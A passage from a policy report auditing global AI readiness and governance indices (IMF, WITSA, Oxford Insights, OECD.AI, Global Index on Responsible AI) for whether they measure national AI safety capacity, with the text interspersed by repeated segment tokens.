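Liankhankhup Guite, an Indian government economist, raised the main objection at the IMF's own statistical forum. Guite (2024), in *Responsible AI Readiness Index*, points out that the regulation and ethics dimension mostly reflects perceptions and does not account for countries' actual laws. Guite's charts of the IMF scores show that the ten leading countries each earned between 0.20 and 0.23 of the 0.25 points available for regulation and ethics, and that all ten scored higher on it than on the other three dimensions. A reader could conclude that these countries had nearly finished regulating AI.

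Guite built an alternative index of 175 countries from published AI documents. In its pillar for national AI laws, policies and frameworks, 48% of countries scored zero, meaning he found none. The scoring is subjective, and a policy on paper may differ from what a government does, but the index does at least cover AI rules.

The weights make the mismatch more serious. If the two entries in the IMF's table count equally, legal adaptability is worth 12.5% of the total score, five times as much as fixed broadband subscriptions. Suppose a government speeds up licences for online payment companies, and its normalised mark for legal adaptability rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Its total rises by 0.025, more than the gap between Singapore and Denmark. If the government instead hires 200 AI testers and gives them the power to stop a release, no indicator measures the change directly. Its score could fall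 if business leaders see the new power as a sign that the law is failing to adapt.

The dimension's name, regulation and ethics, has already influenced how others interpret the results. A World Bank blog post calls regulation and ethics the top driver of success among countries with higher IMF scores than their economies would predict. It concludes that building adaptive legal frameworks and "ethical governance structures" is not a luxury for rich countries. The indicators offer some support for the claim about adaptive law but none for the claim about ethical governance structures, because no indicator records whether such structures exist. Regulation and ethics also makes up a quarter of the IMF score, so part of the relationship between the two follows from how the score is calculated.

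The IMF also worked to validate the source data. It recalculated the index with principal component analysis, which derives the weights from how the indicators vary together, and got equivalent results. This is good evidence that simple averaging did not distort the scores, but both calculations use the same indicators, so neither can show whether an indicator is missing.

### WITSA's Global AI Index 2026

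WITSA released its index in September 2026, when governments already had several years' experience with safety institutes, so a new design could have included them. According to WITSA's *No Economy Is Strong Across All Seven Pillars of AI Development* (2026), the alliance wanted to show governments clearly what their AI ecosystem looks like and what it needs to become. The index tracks 128 economies but scores only 105, because the other 23 lack enough data. It uses 83 indicators in seven pillars: infrastructure, talent, entrepreneurship, use cases, data, policy and investments. WITSA publishes no overall ranking, but readers can make one because every scored economy gets a total from 0 to 100.

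WITSA's design improves on Tortoise's in one respect, because it sets out to measure what economies have built and ignore what they have announced. A pledge of $40 billion should not raise an economy's score until it produces something. A working safety institute would fit this principle, but none of the seven pillars is about safety.

The main finding of WITSA's *The Global AI Index 2026, a Diagnostic of the AI Ecosystem Development* (2026) is that no economy is strong in all seven pillars. The United States falls short on talent and data, Singapore on infrastructure and data, and Sweden on policy. The finding depends on a demanding definition of "strong", because an economy must reach the average score of the 26 best economies on each pillar. An economy ranked 20th on every pillar would be in the top quarter on all of them and could still fail all seven tests. The report blurs this difference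 by stating that no economy places in the top quartile across all seven pillars, which is a stronger claim.

The executive summary instead emphasises that entrepreneurship has the lowest average score of any pillar, 30.6 against 62.8 for data, and is among the three weakest pillars in 89 of the 105 economies. Entrepreneurship and investments also have the strongest correlations with an economy's overall score. WITSA concludes that the scarcest capability is the decisive one. As support, it reports a rank correlation of −0.86 between a pillar's average score and how closely that pillar tracks an economy's standing on the other six. That calculation has only seven data points, one per pillar, and a correlation cannot show that founding more companies would improve the other pillars, because rich countries with good universities may score higher on all of them.

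The result also covers only the capabilities that WITSA chose to measure. Incident response seems scarce too, judging by the World Internet Conference's study, but WITSA could not have found this without indicators for it.

WITSA's measure closest to safety is its Security and Sovereignty sub-pillar, which it describes in terms of cybersecurity and sovereignty frameworks. Of the 105 economies, 90 score higher on this sub-pillar than on Compute and Connectivity. WITSA infers that most economies now have "governance capacity" for AI infrastructure they have not yet built.

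This inference has two problems. First, both scores run from 0 to 100, but the same number can mean something different on each. Suppose most countries have seven of ten recommended cybersecurity laws and score 70, while the leader in computing power has twenty times as much per person as a typical country, which therefore scores 5. The comparison then shows that laws are spread more evenly around the world than computers, but not that the typical country has enough governance. Second, a framework is a document, and WITSA itself says that frameworks arrive first because legislating them is cheaper and faster than building computing capacity. Hiring staff to test AI systems or investigate accidents also takes time and money, so a country could have the framework for years before it had the people.

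The WITSA index also includes public trust, with data for 52 of its 105 economies. WITSA finds that trust is highest in countries such as China, India and Indonesia and lowest in Japan and the Nordic countries. The indicator is numbered 6.07, which suggests that it belongs to the sixth pillar, policy. If so, low trust may be one reason Sweden falls short on that pillar. WITSA describes consent as a constraint on the most developed economies. As with Stanford's sentiment indicator, public worry then counts as a drawback even where it could serve as a warning.

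To make its scores credible, WITSA had a panel of 22 experts, screened for ties to AI vendors, validate the indicators and weights, and it lets any economy contest a figure. These steps help make the figures accurate, but the choice of what to measure still reflects an industry's interests. The companies behind WITSA's member associations benefit when governments build infrastructure and train workers, but they have less reason to want an index that rewards governments for having the power to take products off the market.

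Leaving safety out of the pillars could matter in practice, because WITSA wants the G20's digital economy groups and development lenders to use its data. WITSA also gives each scored economy three pillars to improve, none of which can be safety, and offers briefings, reports and advisory support to help.

### The four-part audit of all three

None of the three indices measures evaluation capacity. Tortoise and WITSA include computing power, but like Stanford's count of supercomputers, it is a poor guide to whether a country has the staff to test AI systems.

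The Tortoise, IMF and WITSA rankings all count research in some form, but none separates safety research from other research. If a country's safety researchers all switched to making models faster, its publication count would stay the same.

WITSA's cybersecurity frameworks are at most a weak proxy for incident response. They may include emergency teams and duties to report attacks, but many AI failures involve no attack. The IMF's count of secure internet servers is an even weaker one, because it measures equipment, not arrangements for responding to incidents.

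Tortoise's measure of AI legislation is a weak proxy for authority to act, and WITSA's sovereignty frameworks may be another. The IMF's dimension on regulation and ethics is not a proxy, because its three indicators would probably not change if a government gained or lost the power to withdraw an AI system.

| Part of safety capacity | Tortoise | IMF | WITSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation capacity | Absent | Absent | Absent |
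| Incident response | Absent | Absent | Weak proxy at most: cybersecurity frameworks |
| Safety research | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Authority to act | Weak proxy: AI in legislation | Absent | Weak proxy at most: sovereignty frameworks |

The findings for the IMF are the most certain, because its list of indicators is short and complete. Tortoise's 2024 edition has 122 indicators under broad headings, and WITSA has 83, so either could include an indicator that touches on safety without the pillar's name showing it. If all indicators were weighted equally, each would count for about 0.8% of the total score in Tortoise's ranking and 1.2% in WITSA's.

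## Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index

Up to 2024, the British consultancy Oxford Insights used its Government AI Readiness Index to measure how ready governments were to use AI in public services. Like Tortoise, the IMF and WITSA, it did not set out to measure how well countries deal with harm from AI. This changed when it redesigned the index for the 2025 edition. *Data Critique*, a page on a University of California website, describes the 2024 method as 40 indicators in three pillars: Government, Technology Sector, and Data and Infrastructure. The pillars had equal weight.

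In the new edition for Oxford Insights, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) ask instead to what extent a government can "harness AI to benefit the public". They score 195 countries on 69 indicators, grouped into 14 dimensions and six pillars. One pillar, Resilience, includes monitoring and preparing for new risks to national safety and security. None of the rankings covered earlier has a pillar with that aim.

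The change matters because governments follow this index, and some set targets based on it. When the 2025 edition came out, Kazakhstan's AI ministry publicised the country's 16-place rise, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Leads Central Asia in Government AI Readiness, Ranks 60th Globally* (2025).

### Why Oxford Insights changed the question

Iida and colleagues give three reasons for the redesign. Public services are only one way AI can benefit people. A government can also buy AI systems, develop them or encourage their use in hospitals and schools. Finally, the new question suits the index's readers better, because governments want broad advice on how to respond to AI.

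The remaining reason Iida and colleagues give is that good outcomes from AI are not inevitable, and its problems grow in scale and severity as people use more capable systems for more important purposes. Governments therefore have to reduce the harm as well as spread the benefits, and an index about public services could not show whether they do. This reasoning, from the maker of a mainstream ranking, comes close to the argument for measuring safety capacity.

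Puerta Pereira classified the index under AI development in September 2025, three months before the redesign. The new edition would fit better in his category for indices that cover both development and governance.

### What each pillar is worth

Iida and colleagues print every country's six pillar scores, but their report contains neither the pillar weights nor a list of the 69 indicators. Anyone can work out the weights from the scores, however:

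| Pillar | Share of total score | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Infrastructure | 25% | Computing power, technical infrastructure, data |
| Development and Diffusion | 25% | AI companies, skills, research, use of AI by businesses |
| Governance | 15% | Principles for AI, the government's own practices, help with compliance |
| Public Sector Adoption | 15% | Trials of AI in government, online public services |
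| Policy Capacity | 10% | National AI policy, resources for it, international cooperation |
| Resilience | 10% | Social, economic and environmental effects of AI, risks to safety and security |

France, for example, gets 0.25 × 76.27 for infrastructure, 0.25 × 68.20 for development, 0.15 × 90.00 for governance, 0.15 × 97.18 for adoption, 0.10 × 77.50 for policy and 0.10 × 88.63 for resilience. These add up to 80.81, the total Oxford Insights reports. The same weights reproduce 14 of the 16 country totals in the text to within 0.01 points.

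The exceptions are Australia and New Zealand, whose printed totals are probably wrong. Australia is listed ninth with 73.11, but Canada is twelfth with a higher score of 74.66. Calculating Australia's total using the weights gives 75.73, which fits ninth place.

Infrastructure and industry account for half of the score, and Resilience for a tenth. If Britain closed its safety institute and its Resilience score fell by 10 points as a result, its total would fall by one point. A gain of four points on AI Infrastructure would offset the loss.

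Safety and security must account for less than 10% of the total, because the Resilience pillar also covers the social, economic and environmental effects of AI. If the pillar's four topics had equal shares, safety and security would account for 2.5%.

### What earns points for Resilience

The regional chapters best indicate what Oxford Insights looks for. Iida and colleagues attribute the Pacific's Resilience ranking, fifth of nine regions, to Australia and New Zealand, which they say have safety institutes and belong to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They also mention institutes and membership when discussing East Asia's score. The chapter on sub-Saharan Africa records whether national strategies promise to monitor AI risks and whether they include a method for assessing those risks.

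| What Oxford Insights records | Kind of evidence | What could change without affecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Membership of the international network | Membership | The number of testers at home |
| A national institute that monitors AI risk | An organisation | Its staff, budget and access to models |
| A promise in the national strategy to monitor risks | Document | Whether anyone does the monitoring |
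| A detailed method for assessing risks | Document | Whether anyone applies the method |

None of these directly records a working capability. The last one comes nearest, because methods are part of evaluation capacity. It also distinguishes between countries better than a simple promise does. Thirteen countries in sub-Saharan Africa have promised to monitor risks, but only four have set out a detailed method.

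Even so, this improves on Stanford's ranking, in which Britain received no points for its safety institute. A government that founds an institute or joins the network will probably score higher in Oxford Insights' index.

Much of the Resilience score must come from something other than preparation for AI risks. Kiribati, a Pacific island state, scored 0 for Policy Capacity, so Oxford Insights found essentially no AI policy there. It still scored 41.58 for Resilience, more than Malaysia (38.33) or Thailand (37.35). Yemen, which has been through years of war, scored lowest, at 7.46. General economic and social conditions would explain both results, and Iida and colleagues say they measure "wider economic features" alongside those specific to AI.

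Such conditions help a country absorb job losses, as in the IMF's index, but the published scores don't separate them from preparation for AI risks.

### Resilience scores and overall ranks

The countries that lead the overall ranking are not always the ones that do best on Resilience.

| Country | Overall rank | Resilience score |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 11th | 90.01 |
| France | 2nd | 88.63 |
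| Britain | 3rd | 83.30 |
| United States | 1st | 78.28 |
| China | 8th | 77.34 |
| Kenya | 68th | 70.74 |
| Netherlands | 4th | 66.61 |
| United Arab Emirates | 19th | 43.15 |
| Kiribati | 150th | 41.58 |

Denmark scores highest on the Resilience pillar, and the United States comes ninth. The United Arab Emirates has almost the same infrastructure score as Singapore but a lower Resilience score than Fiji. Its overall rank of 19th does not show this weakness, and a Resilience score of zero would lower its total by only 4.3 points.

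Kenya is the most surprising case, ranking 18th on Resilience, ahead of Canada and the Netherlands. It is the only sub-Saharan African country in the network of safety institutes. Neighbouring Uganda and Tanzania, which are not members, scored 33.65 and 35.98. Membership probably helped Kenya, although the published scores do not show by how much. Membership can give a country access to other institutes' methods, but it does not show that Kenya could test an advanced model itself.

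### The Governance pillar accepts rules without force

Governance carries more weight than Resilience. Iida and colleagues define it by principles that protect people's rights and society's interests, although its name might suggest a government's authority to act. A government earns credit for promoting these principles, following them in its own work and helping companies comply with the rules.

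The definition covers three kinds of evidence:

- Principles are documents. Namibia is the only country in sub-Saharan Africa that has published guidelines on AI ethics, while 14 others are preparing principles.
- Public-sector practices can be working capabilities, if officials really do check the AI systems they buy. A written procedure would be a document.
- Help with compliance may include regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision. A sandbox is a working arrangement. Brazil's had selected three companies by October 2025.

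Membership plays no obvious part in this pillar. International cooperation belongs to Policy Capacity.

Many countries have identical Governance scores, which suggests that the pillar relies heavily on questions with a few fixed answers. Bahrain, Mauritius, Peru, Slovakia, Slovenia and the United Arab Emirates all score 72.50. Questions such as "Has the government published AI principles?" would produce ties like this, whereas counts of staff or inspections rarely would.

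Oxford Insights deliberately avoids favouring binding law. Iida and colleagues argue that governments work in different political systems and some may reach the same goals through soft law, meaning guidelines and voluntary codes that courts cannot enforce. This position is reasonable for a global index, because a voluntary code that companies follow may protect people better than a law that the government ignores.

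However, the difference between a binding law and a voluntary code is crucial for authority to act, because a voluntary code gives a regulator no way to force a company to withdraw a dangerous system. The Governance scores do not show which countries have that power. Vietnam scored 88.05 while it was still drafting its AI law, according to Iida and colleagues, and El Salvador scored 49.75 although it already had one.

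### China's rise from 23rd to 8th

China rose from 23rd in the 2024 edition to eighth in 2025. Iida and colleagues attribute the rise to growing evidence of China's strength. In 2024 its researchers published as much on AI as those of the United States, Britain and the European Union combined. Chinese companies built models that rivalled Western ones at a fraction of the cost, and the state put more than $140 billion into the chip industry.

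The redesign also favoured China. China ranks highest in AI Infrastructure and in Development and Diffusion, where only the United States scores higher, and these two pillars now make up half of the total score. On Public Sector Adoption, the pillar closest to the old question, China scored 49.02, below the global average of 54 and far below its scores on the other five pillars.

The weights alone are worth several places. If all six pillars counted equally, as the three pillars did in 2024, China would come 12th.

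To separate progress from the change of method, Oxford Insights would have to score the same year under both the old and new methods. If China had come 20th in 2025 under the old method, for example, three of the 15 places it rose would reflect changes in China and its rivals, and the other 12 would reflect the redesign. Iida and colleagues publish no such comparison, so the ranks don't show how much of China's rise came from the redesign.

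The same problem affects other countries. Spain rose from 31st to 13th in the year it launched a national AI safety regulator, and it ranks sixth on the new Resilience pillar. But it might have risen without the regulator, because the other pillars are also new.

Comparisons within the 2025 edition are safer because Oxford Insights assessed every country by the same method. They show, for example, that China is well ahead of India on infrastructure as Oxford Insights defines it. But the evidence can still be uneven. Iida and colleagues think China deserves a higher rank, because outsiders can see little of how its government uses AI. If China's score for Public Sector Adoption equalled South Korea's 79.23, its total would be nearly the same as that of France, which ranked second.

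This dependence on visible evidence would also affect any safety indicator. A government that tests AI models in secret, perhaps for good security reasons, would look less prepared than one that publishes a plan for testing them. Oxford Insights invites governments to submit evidence of their work, which helps fill gaps but also benefits governments that document their work well.

### The correction of January 2026

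Oxford Insights released the 2025 edition on December 22, 2025, and replaced it in January. In a correction notice, it said that the December version contained incorrect scores and rankings, but did not explain what went wrong. By then, newspapers and governments had publicised the old figures.

Cruz (2025) reported in *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* that China ranked sixth and the Philippines 49th. Middle East AI News reported in *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness* that Egypt ranked 51st.

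| Country | 2024 edition | December 2025 version | January 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 3rd | 8th | 5th |
| China | 23rd | 6th | 8th |
| Philippines | 56th | 49th | 43rd |
| Egypt | 65th | 51st | 52nd |
| Kazakhstan | 76th | 60th | 58th |

South Korea is the clearest example of how a wrong rank can mislead. Asia Business Daily's *Policy Leadership but Infrastructure Falls Short... Korea's AI Readiness Overtaken by China* (2025) treated the country's fall to eighth place as a sign that it was losing ground, and concluded that it should shift its strategy towards infrastructure and implementation. The corrected version contradicts the headline, placing South Korea three places ahead of China. South Korea's infrastructure score rose from 63.37 to 68.21, and its rank on that pillar from 17th to 13th, though it may still need more computing power.

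China's score rose in the correction, from 75.55 to about 76.27, but its rank fell by two places. This can happen because the leading countries' scores are close together. By the same calculation, less than 1.5 points separate Britain in third place from China in eighth.

The correction also shows roughly how far a rank can move when neither the country nor the method changes. It raised the Philippines by six places, almost as many as the seven the country had supposedly climbed in a year. More than two-thirds of the increase in the Philippine total came from Governance, where the score rose by exactly 12.50 points, which looks like a change to one or two fixed answers. A rise of six or seven places may therefore reflect only a change in the index's data.

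Some of the text still seems to date from December. Iida and colleagues say the Philippines rose seven places, but its corrected rank makes the rise 13 places. They also put New Zealand 38th in the text but 37th in the table.

At the end of October 2026, the Oxford Insights website still listed the 2025 edition as the latest. Iida and colleagues plan to refine their approach further in the 2026 edition.

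### The four-part audit

Oxford Insights has a proxy for evaluation capacity, because it takes safety institutes and membership of their network into account.

A government's promise to monitor AI risks is at most a weak proxy for its ability to respond to incidents. It can monitor risks by reading research papers and still have no way for a hospital to report a failure and no team to investigate it.

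The index's Development and Diffusion pillar covers AI research in general, but none of the six pillar definitions specifically mentions research on making AI systems safe.

Governance is a weak proxy for authority to act, because binding laws and voluntary codes can both raise the score.

| Part of safety capacity | Finding | Nearest evidence | Upper limit on its share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
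| Evaluation capacity | Measured by a proxy | Safety institutes, network membership | 10%, shared with the rest of Resilience |
| Incident response | Weak proxy at most | Promises to monitor AI risks | 10%, shared with the rest of Resilience |
| Safety research | Absent | None | 0% |
| Authority to act | Measured by a weak proxy | Laws, principles and voluntary codes | 15%, shared with the rest of Governance |

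These findings are less certain than those for Stanford and the IMF because they rest on pillar definitions and regional chapters, not a full list of indicators. If the full list includes even one indicator on, for example, a legal duty to report AI incidents, the second finding would change to "measured directly".

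## The OECD.AI Index

The OECD.AI Index, released on February 19, 2026, measures how far the OECD's 38 member countries have implemented its Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, which members adopted in 2019 and updated in May 2024. The index therefore uses a standard that governments had already agreed on, whereas Oxford Insights had to decide for itself what governments ought to do about AI. It combines 28 indicators, all specific to AI, according to the OECD.

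The index could carry unusual weight with officials. Its developers presented the method and results to the member governments' working party on AI five times, and a group of outside experts met eight times over two years to advise on it. A minister would also find it harder to dismiss a bad score from an organisation their government belongs to than one from a newspaper or a consultancy.

### Five policy areas and their first leaders

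The Recommendation contains ten principles. Five set out what trustworthy AI should be like and address everyone who builds or runs AI systems, while the other five tell governments which policies to adopt. The index has five components, one for each of the policy recommendations. Girich, Ermokhin and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring international legal regulation trends to develop legislation in the digital economy*, a bulletin from the Gaidar Institute in Moscow, name the leading countries in each:

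| Policy area | Leading country |
|---|---|
| Investing in AI research and development | United States and Britain |
| Fostering an inclusive ecosystem for AI, including infrastructure | United States |
| Shaping an enabling governance and policy environment | United States |
| Building human capacity and preparing for changes in the labour market | Switzerland |
| International co-operation for trustworthy AI | Luxembourg |

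The OECD calculated results for 2023 and 2024 and found wide gaps between countries and between the index's components, according to *ОЕСР* (2026), a summary by Ukraine's national repository of academic texts (NRAT). The most recent scores were therefore more than a year old when they were released. California's requirement to report AI incidents, signed into law in September 2025, came too late to affect them.

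China and Singapore, which do well in several other rankings, are missing because they are not OECD members. Girich and colleagues say a later edition could include them.

The OECD says that the index "is not intended as a country ranking" and does not prescribe policies. It also warns that scores may change from year to year because the indicators or data have changed, a warning that would have helped readers of the Oxford Insights index. But the index is still a composite indicator built for comparing countries, and readers will use it to rank them. Within the month, Girich and colleagues had worked out where Russia would rank on one of the indicators.

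### What the indicators count

The indicators that Girich and colleagues mention include:

- high-quality scientific publications on AI
- patent applications
- fibre-optic connections
- data-centre clusters with AI chips
- use of AI by public authorities
- regulatory sandboxes for AI
- the inflow of AI specialists

Much of the data comes from outside government, such as from LinkedIn for specialists, GitHub for software projects, and the research group Epoch AI for large models and chip clusters. The index has 28 indicators, so each accounts for an average of 3.6% of the total.

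Girich and colleagues' calculation for Russia shows how one of these indicators works. The OECD converts the capacity of clusters that Epoch AI has confirmed and that were running by 2024 into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. It divides that number by the population aged 15 to 64 and uses the min-max formula to rescale the result from 0 to 1. Russia had seven such clusters, equivalent to about 1,570 H100s, for 94 million people of that age, or 16.7 chips per million. Switzerland had the most, with 2,943 per million, and the lowest countries had none, so Russia would score 16.7 ÷ 2,943 = 0.0057.

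Britain scores even lower, at 0.0037, with 10.9 chips per million. That puts it last among the 21 OECD members with a confirmed cluster, although it shares the lead in research and was one of the first countries to found a safety institute. The figure implies fewer than 500 chips in the whole country, and it is hard to believe that British researchers can use so few. They can rent computing power abroad, and the index counts only clusters that Epoch AI has confirmed.

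If Britain bought 1,000 H100s for its safety institute and Epoch AI confirmed the purchase, Britain's score on this indicator would roughly triple, to 0.011. If the indicator had an average weight, Britain's total score would rise by about 0.03% of the maximum. The increase would be the same if a bank bought the chips to run a customer-service chatbot.

### The safety principle is in the other half

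The OECD originally planned a broader index. According to *AI Index*, an OECD web page from the planning stage, policymakers needed a way to judge whether AI policies and practices were trustworthy as well as innovative. The index was to draw on all ten principles and cover things that other indices missed, including trust in AI and AI's environmental impact.

None of the examples from Girich and colleagues covers either topic. Most measure how much AI a country produces or how well equipped it is to produce more. The sandboxes come closest to trustworthiness, because a regulator supervises the companies that use them, but they are mainly meant to help new products reach the market.

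The choice of principles largely explains the change. The index has no separate component for five of the principles, which make up half of the Recommendation. One of these is "robustness, security and safety". Since the 2024 update, it has called for ways to override, repair or safely shut down AI systems that risk causing undue harm, which is close to the subject of this audit.

An index of what governments do could cover the principle, even though it applies mainly to developers and operators, because governments decide whether anyone checks that developers follow it. The index could record whether governments provide for such checks. There is a reasonable argument for leaving the principle out, since such an index should perhaps concentrate on the recommendations addressed to governments.

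The other likely reason is the availability of data. The OECD uses AI-specific figures "wherever available" and makes wider coverage depend on comparable data. This approach avoids the IMF's problem of scoring AI regulation with general surveys about government, but it favours topics on which someone already publishes figures for dozens of countries.

As with Stanford's ranking, a lack of data hardly justifies leaving safety institutes out of the index. In 2024, while the experts were still working on the index, the OECD noted in a blog post that countries were setting up specialised bodies to evaluate the capabilities and risks of AI systems.

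The choice of experts may also have mattered. The group included people from Stanford HAI, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and the Chilean centre CENIA, all of which produce AI indices. These experts know the measurement problems well, but relying on them is also the kind of borrowing among index makers that Erkkilä criticised.

The OECD could later add what the index omits. NRAT's summary describes the index as modular, meaning that the OECD can add indicators as it develops them, and the OECD updates the index every year.

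### The safety data the OECD already holds

The OECD has three sources of information on AI safety besides the index, but Girich and colleagues list none of them among the index's data sources.

The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is the largest. It searches news reports for incidents, in which an AI system has caused harm, and hazards, in which one plausibly could have. An OECD (2026) paper sorts these reports into 14 thematic clusters. It was scheduled for February 10, nine days before the index came out. The clusters help show what kinds of harm journalists write about, but not whether a government investigated any of the cases.

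The common reporting framework, published in February 2025, lists 29 criteria for describing an AI incident. Its purpose, according to the OECD's *AI Incidents*, is to make reports consistent so that officials and companies in one country can learn from failures in another. For example, hospitals in two countries might find that the same diagnostic system fails on the same type of scan. If one hospital names the system and its version but the other reports only "a software error", nobody will connect the two failures.

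The framework would be useful for incident response, but it is a template and contains no data about countries. It becomes evidence of a country's capacity only when a government adopts it and assigns someone to read the reports.

The third source is the reporting framework of the Hiroshima process, which the G7 countries began in 2023. Organisations that develop advanced AI can voluntarily submit reports on how they manage risks. The OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* describes the goal as making those measures transparent and easier to compare. The reports describe companies, not states. If the OECD added them up by country, the United States would probably do well because so many AI developers have their headquarters there, but the total would not show whether American officials could check any of the reports' claims.

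These sources could enter the scores indirectly. For instance, a component on international co-operation might give a country credit for taking part in the Hiroshima process. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), a methodology paper for another index, describes the OECD's indicators as covering policy, infrastructure, research, jobs and skills, and international co-operation. Its description does not mention incidents or safety testing.

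### Why incident counts are hard to read

The OECD is probably right to keep the number of incidents out of its country scores. The number depends on at least three things:

recorded incidents = amount of AI in use × rate of harm × share of incidents that someone reports

In a hypothetical example, hospitals in two countries use AI to recommend treatments. To keep the arithmetic simple, each hospital has at most one incident a year.

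| | Country C | Country D |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals using AI | 1,000 | 500 |
| Hospitals with an incident | 2% | 10% |
| Actual incidents | 20 | 50 |
| Share that the press reports | 80% | 10% |
| Recorded incidents | 16 | 5 |
| Recorded incidents per 100 hospitals | 1.6 | 1.0 |

C has more than three times as many recorded incidents as D, although a hospital in D is five times as likely to have an incident. C's hospitals use more AI, and its newspapers are free to report what goes wrong. Dividing by the number of hospitals corrects for the greater use of AI but not for the freer press, so C still looks worse.

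Correcting for reporting requires knowing how many incidents went unreported. A research team could estimate that number by auditing a sample of hospitals, but not from news articles alone.

Suppose D's government requires hospitals to report every AI failure and publishes the results. If the share of failures that becomes known rises from 10% to 80%, the count rises from 5 to 40 in a year, even though the hospitals are no more dangerous. An index that deducted points for incidents would lower D's score for improving its incident response. Awarding points for incidents would be no better, because a country could then raise its score by having more accidents.

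Incidents are also often hard to assign to one country. If an American company's chatbot gives a patient in Kenya dangerous advice and a British newspaper breaks the story, an index maker could assign the case to any of the three countries. Assigning it to Kenya would give information about where people were harmed, assigning it to the United States would give information about the developer, and assigning it to Britain would mostly measure press coverage.

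Definitions add further uncertainty. The OECD warns in a note to its incident data that methods for measuring AI are still evolving and that problems of definition can affect the results. Two compilers reading the same articles will reach different totals if one counts a deepfake video as a single incident and the other counts one incident for each election candidate it targets.

The OECD's incident counts are more useful for comparing types of incident than for comparing countries. If reports of faulty medical advice grow much faster than reports of other AI failures in the same newspapers, a regulator has good reason to investigate. The Global Index for AI Safety, compiled in Beijing, nevertheless uses the OECD's data to score countries.

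### The four-part audit

| Part of safety capacity | Finding | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation capacity | Absent | Clusters of AI chips |
| Incident response | Absent | None |
| Safety research | Absent | Publications on AI |
| Authority to act | Weak proxy at most | Governance and policy environment |

These findings are based on the definitions of the five components and the indicators that Girich and colleagues name. The international component could still include a proxy for evaluation capacity, such as membership of the network of safety institutes, which Oxford Insights takes into account.

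Safety research would be the easiest gap to close. The OECD finds AI papers through OpenAlex, an open database that tags publications with about 65,000 topics. The OECD selects papers tagged as AI or machine learning but doesn't separate out those on safety. If the tags are fine enough to identify safety papers, the OECD could count them separately without collecting new data.

Incident response is harder to measure. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of research on national control over AI, used the OECD's component scores together with IMF and World Bank data to compare the United States, China and France. It found that such indicators describe resources and favourable conditions but largely do not measure whether institutions can correct a mistake. To correct one, evidence of the problem has to reach a body with the power to demand a response. A country could have excellent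 universities, sandboxes and fibre-optic cables but no way for evidence to reach such a body.

Tran also points out that regulators may have strong legal powers but too few qualified staff to use them. The OECD's policy component probably doesn't measure even those powers. The United States ranks first on it for 2024, although it had no general federal law that let an official withdraw a dangerous AI system. The European Union's AI Act, which gives national authorities that power, entered into force in August 2024 and covers many OECD members. Most of its provisions did not yet apply that year, which may partly explain why none of those members came first. But the component's title refers to an "enabling" environment, and a power to stop AI systems would not obviously raise a country's score.

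## The Global Index on Responsible AI and the AI and Democratic Values Index

Two other indices focus mainly on protecting people. The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, publishes the Global Index on Responsible AI. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a Washington advocacy group, publishes the AI and Democratic Values Index. "Responsible AI" has a much broader meaning here than in Stanford's ranking, where Fattorini and colleagues measure it by conference papers. Both groups examine what governments have promised and done, so they could in principle record whether a state can deal with a dangerous AI system.

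### The case for ranking countries by rights

The makers of both indexes see their work as a correction. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) describes its rights-based research as a counterbalance to the emphasis on efficiency in much discussion of AI. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) deliberately left patents, publications, investment and effects on employment out of its index. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values 2022* (2023) calls these important measures of the AI economy, but says the index is about human rights, the rule of law and democratic government.

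By the end of 2021, governments had agreed to many principles for AI, including a UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics that all 193 member states adopted. There was little data on what governments did afterwards, especially outside Europe and North America. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2024), in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024*, argue that responsible AI stays abstract until somebody tracks commitments, practices and progress.

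Another argument for an index of rights is that governments themselves can misuse AI. Researchers for the second edition found credible evidence of such misuse in 35 of 135 countries, according to the announcement published by the EU-Africa Chamber. A state with skilled testers and the power to seize any AI model would do well on all four parts of safety capacity, yet could still use facial recognition to track its critics. A measure of safety capacity therefore cannot replace an index of rights. Whether an index of rights can also measure safety capacity depends on the evidence its makers accept.

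### How the first Global Index scored countries

Adams and colleagues covered 138 countries, 41 of them in Africa. A researcher in each country answered 1,862 questions, 98 for each of 19 themes, about the period from November 2021 to November 2023. The themes include gender equality, children's rights, public procurement and safety. Researchers collected three kinds of evidence on each theme:

- Government frameworks are laws, regulations, policies, strategies and guidelines.
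- Government actions are steps to develop or carry out a framework, or government initiatives on the theme where no framework exists.
- Non-state initiatives are work by universities, civil society groups and companies.

Each kind of evidence forms a pillar. A country's score for each pillar is the average of its marks on the 19 themes, so safety, as one theme, accounts for about 5.3% of that score.

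The team adjusts the pillar scores because laws have less effect where courts are weak or officials are corrupt. It bases the adjustment on World Bank data on the rule of law, regulatory quality, government effectiveness and control of corruption. It also uses ratings of free expression and freedom of association from Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights. Finally, it weights the adjusted scores and adds them up.

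Suppose the adjustment is a simple multiplication, and two countries both earn 60 for their frameworks. If one has a coefficient of 0.9 and the other 0.5, their scores become 54 and 30. This is a better use of general data on government than the IMF's, because a well-run state without any AI rules would score 0.9 × 0 = 0.

The adjustment adds no information about AI. If the second country reformed its courts and its coefficient rose to 0.7, its score would rise from 30 to 42, even if nobody had hired a tester or changed an AI policy. Adams and colleagues say they do not measure the quality or performance of the frameworks they find, and instead use government actions and the outside data as proxies.

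### What earned points for safety

The theme closest to safety capacity is "safety, accuracy and reliability". Its official guide, by Adams and Stone (2025), *Safety Accuracy and Reliability Thematic Area Narrative*, describes AI safety as the use of technical solutions to make sure that systems work reliably, cause no new harm and do not increase existing risks. It illustrates each kind of evidence with an example from Japan:

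| Evidence | What counts | Japanese example |
|---|---|---|
| Government frameworks | Laws, policies, draft policies, guidelines | Guidelines for assessing the reliability of AI in industrial plant safety |
| Government actions | Drafting a bill, setting up a working group, creating a body to check compliance | Work on AI standards, hosting international meetings about them |
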